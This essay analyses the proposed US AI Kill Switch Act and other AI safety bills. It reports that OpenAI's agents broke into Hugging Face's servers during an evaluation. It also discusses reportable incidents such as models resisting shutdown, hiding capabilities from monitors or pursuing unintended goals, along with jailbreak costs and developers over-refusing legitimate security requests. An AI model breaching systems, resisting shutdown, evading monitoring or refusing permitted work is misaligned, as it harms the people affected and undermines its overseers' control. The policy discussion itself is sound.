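Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI models. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover an AI system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill exempts companies that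 provide such systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes:

- the model resisting a lawful shutdown or hiding what it can do from monitoring
- the model doing something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
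- the model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control

After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order anything from the suspension of a single account to a full shutdown. A company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey the order while the department reconsidered.

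The bill does not mention jailbreaks, and Amazon's June finding involved no deaths and no attempt to resist a shutdown. But the bill's definition of loss of control has no damage threshold. A jailbroken model pursues the user's goal, which the developer may well not have intended. If it helped someone attack a power company, an official could argue that it had disobeyed its developer in a matter of critical infrastructure, which is one of the bill's examples of loss of control. The text allows this reading, though it is a stretch, since the sponsors were probably thinking of models that misbehave without being jailbroken.

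An incident is covered only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured, adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. It does not specify who must run the test, so an outside researcher's test could count as well as the developer's own. But someone who works through a public chatbot may struggle to show that the environment was controlled. "Other structured testing", which the bill does not define, might cover that person's work.

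Even so, the exclusion would do very little for outside researchers. The developer would not have to report the event, and the department could not issue an emergency order over it. Researchers have no duties under the bill, so they do not need an exemption from it. Their main risk is losing their accounts, and the bill may slightly increase that risk. Companies would have to be able to suspend any user whom they or the department consider likely to break the terms of service, which usually forbid jailbreaking. This clause has no exception for testing, though it does not require companies to suspend anyone.

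The exclusion may also be too generous to developers. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* argues that it would leave out the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were in an OpenAI evaluation. That may be right, though the break-in happened on another company's servers, which were hardly a controlled environment. Lawmakers could settle the question by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

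Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Other plans in Congress

Federal law may soon override some of the state definitions. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from putting new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping more protective state laws. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

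*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a plan with mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers, which states could strengthen. AP expects Democrats to have a new opportunity to legislate when they take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

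Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*), outside evaluators would report imminent catastrophic risks to the Commerce Department, which would have to convince a federal judge before it could halt a release. The threshold is the same as California's. These rules would have made the June order much harder to issue, which is an obvious attraction for Anthropic. They would also have given the company and its customers a ruling from a judge outside the dispute.

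### The case for developer duties, and the risk of over-blocking

Placing duties on developers avoids several problems with punishing users. Nobody has to prove what a user intended or decide whether a prompt is protected speech. The developer can change its safeguards before any harm occurs, whereas Microsoft sued Storm-2139 only after harm had occurred.

Another reason to legislate is that some companies' models are much easier to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports universal jailbreaks for under $300 each in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Customers may not push developers with weaker safeguards to improve, because jailbreaks rarely harm them and they may like a model that refuses less. Michigan's approach would at least expose weak safeguards through audits and reports. The EU code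 goes further and calls for safeguards that withstand attacks.

The main objection is that developers will block too many legitimate requests. A regulator can fine a company for letting a dangerous request through, but not for refusing a legitimate one, and the models in earlier tests already refused many defenders. The incentive to refuse would probably be strongest under a broad duty of care like the one in the Senate draft, because a company that doesn't know what counts as reasonable care has good reason to refuse whenever it is unsure.

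There is little sign of this effect so far. California's SB 53 had been in force for eight months when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's cyber safeguards in September. OpenAI had removed its outer filters for many verified defenders in August. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to explain what they do, so stricter laws could have a different effect.

Lawmakers could also correct the imbalance directly. disclose.io wants every bill to state that nothing in it requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. The bills do not require this anyway, but saying so would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the company answers requests for exploits. Lawmakers could also make developers publish how often they refuse legitimate requests, alongside the risk reports they already have to write.

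Both changes would help a penetration tester. The sentence from disclose.io would not help someone who jailbreaks a hosted model to study its safeguards, because that person is testing the model itself, and most developers have not authorised that.
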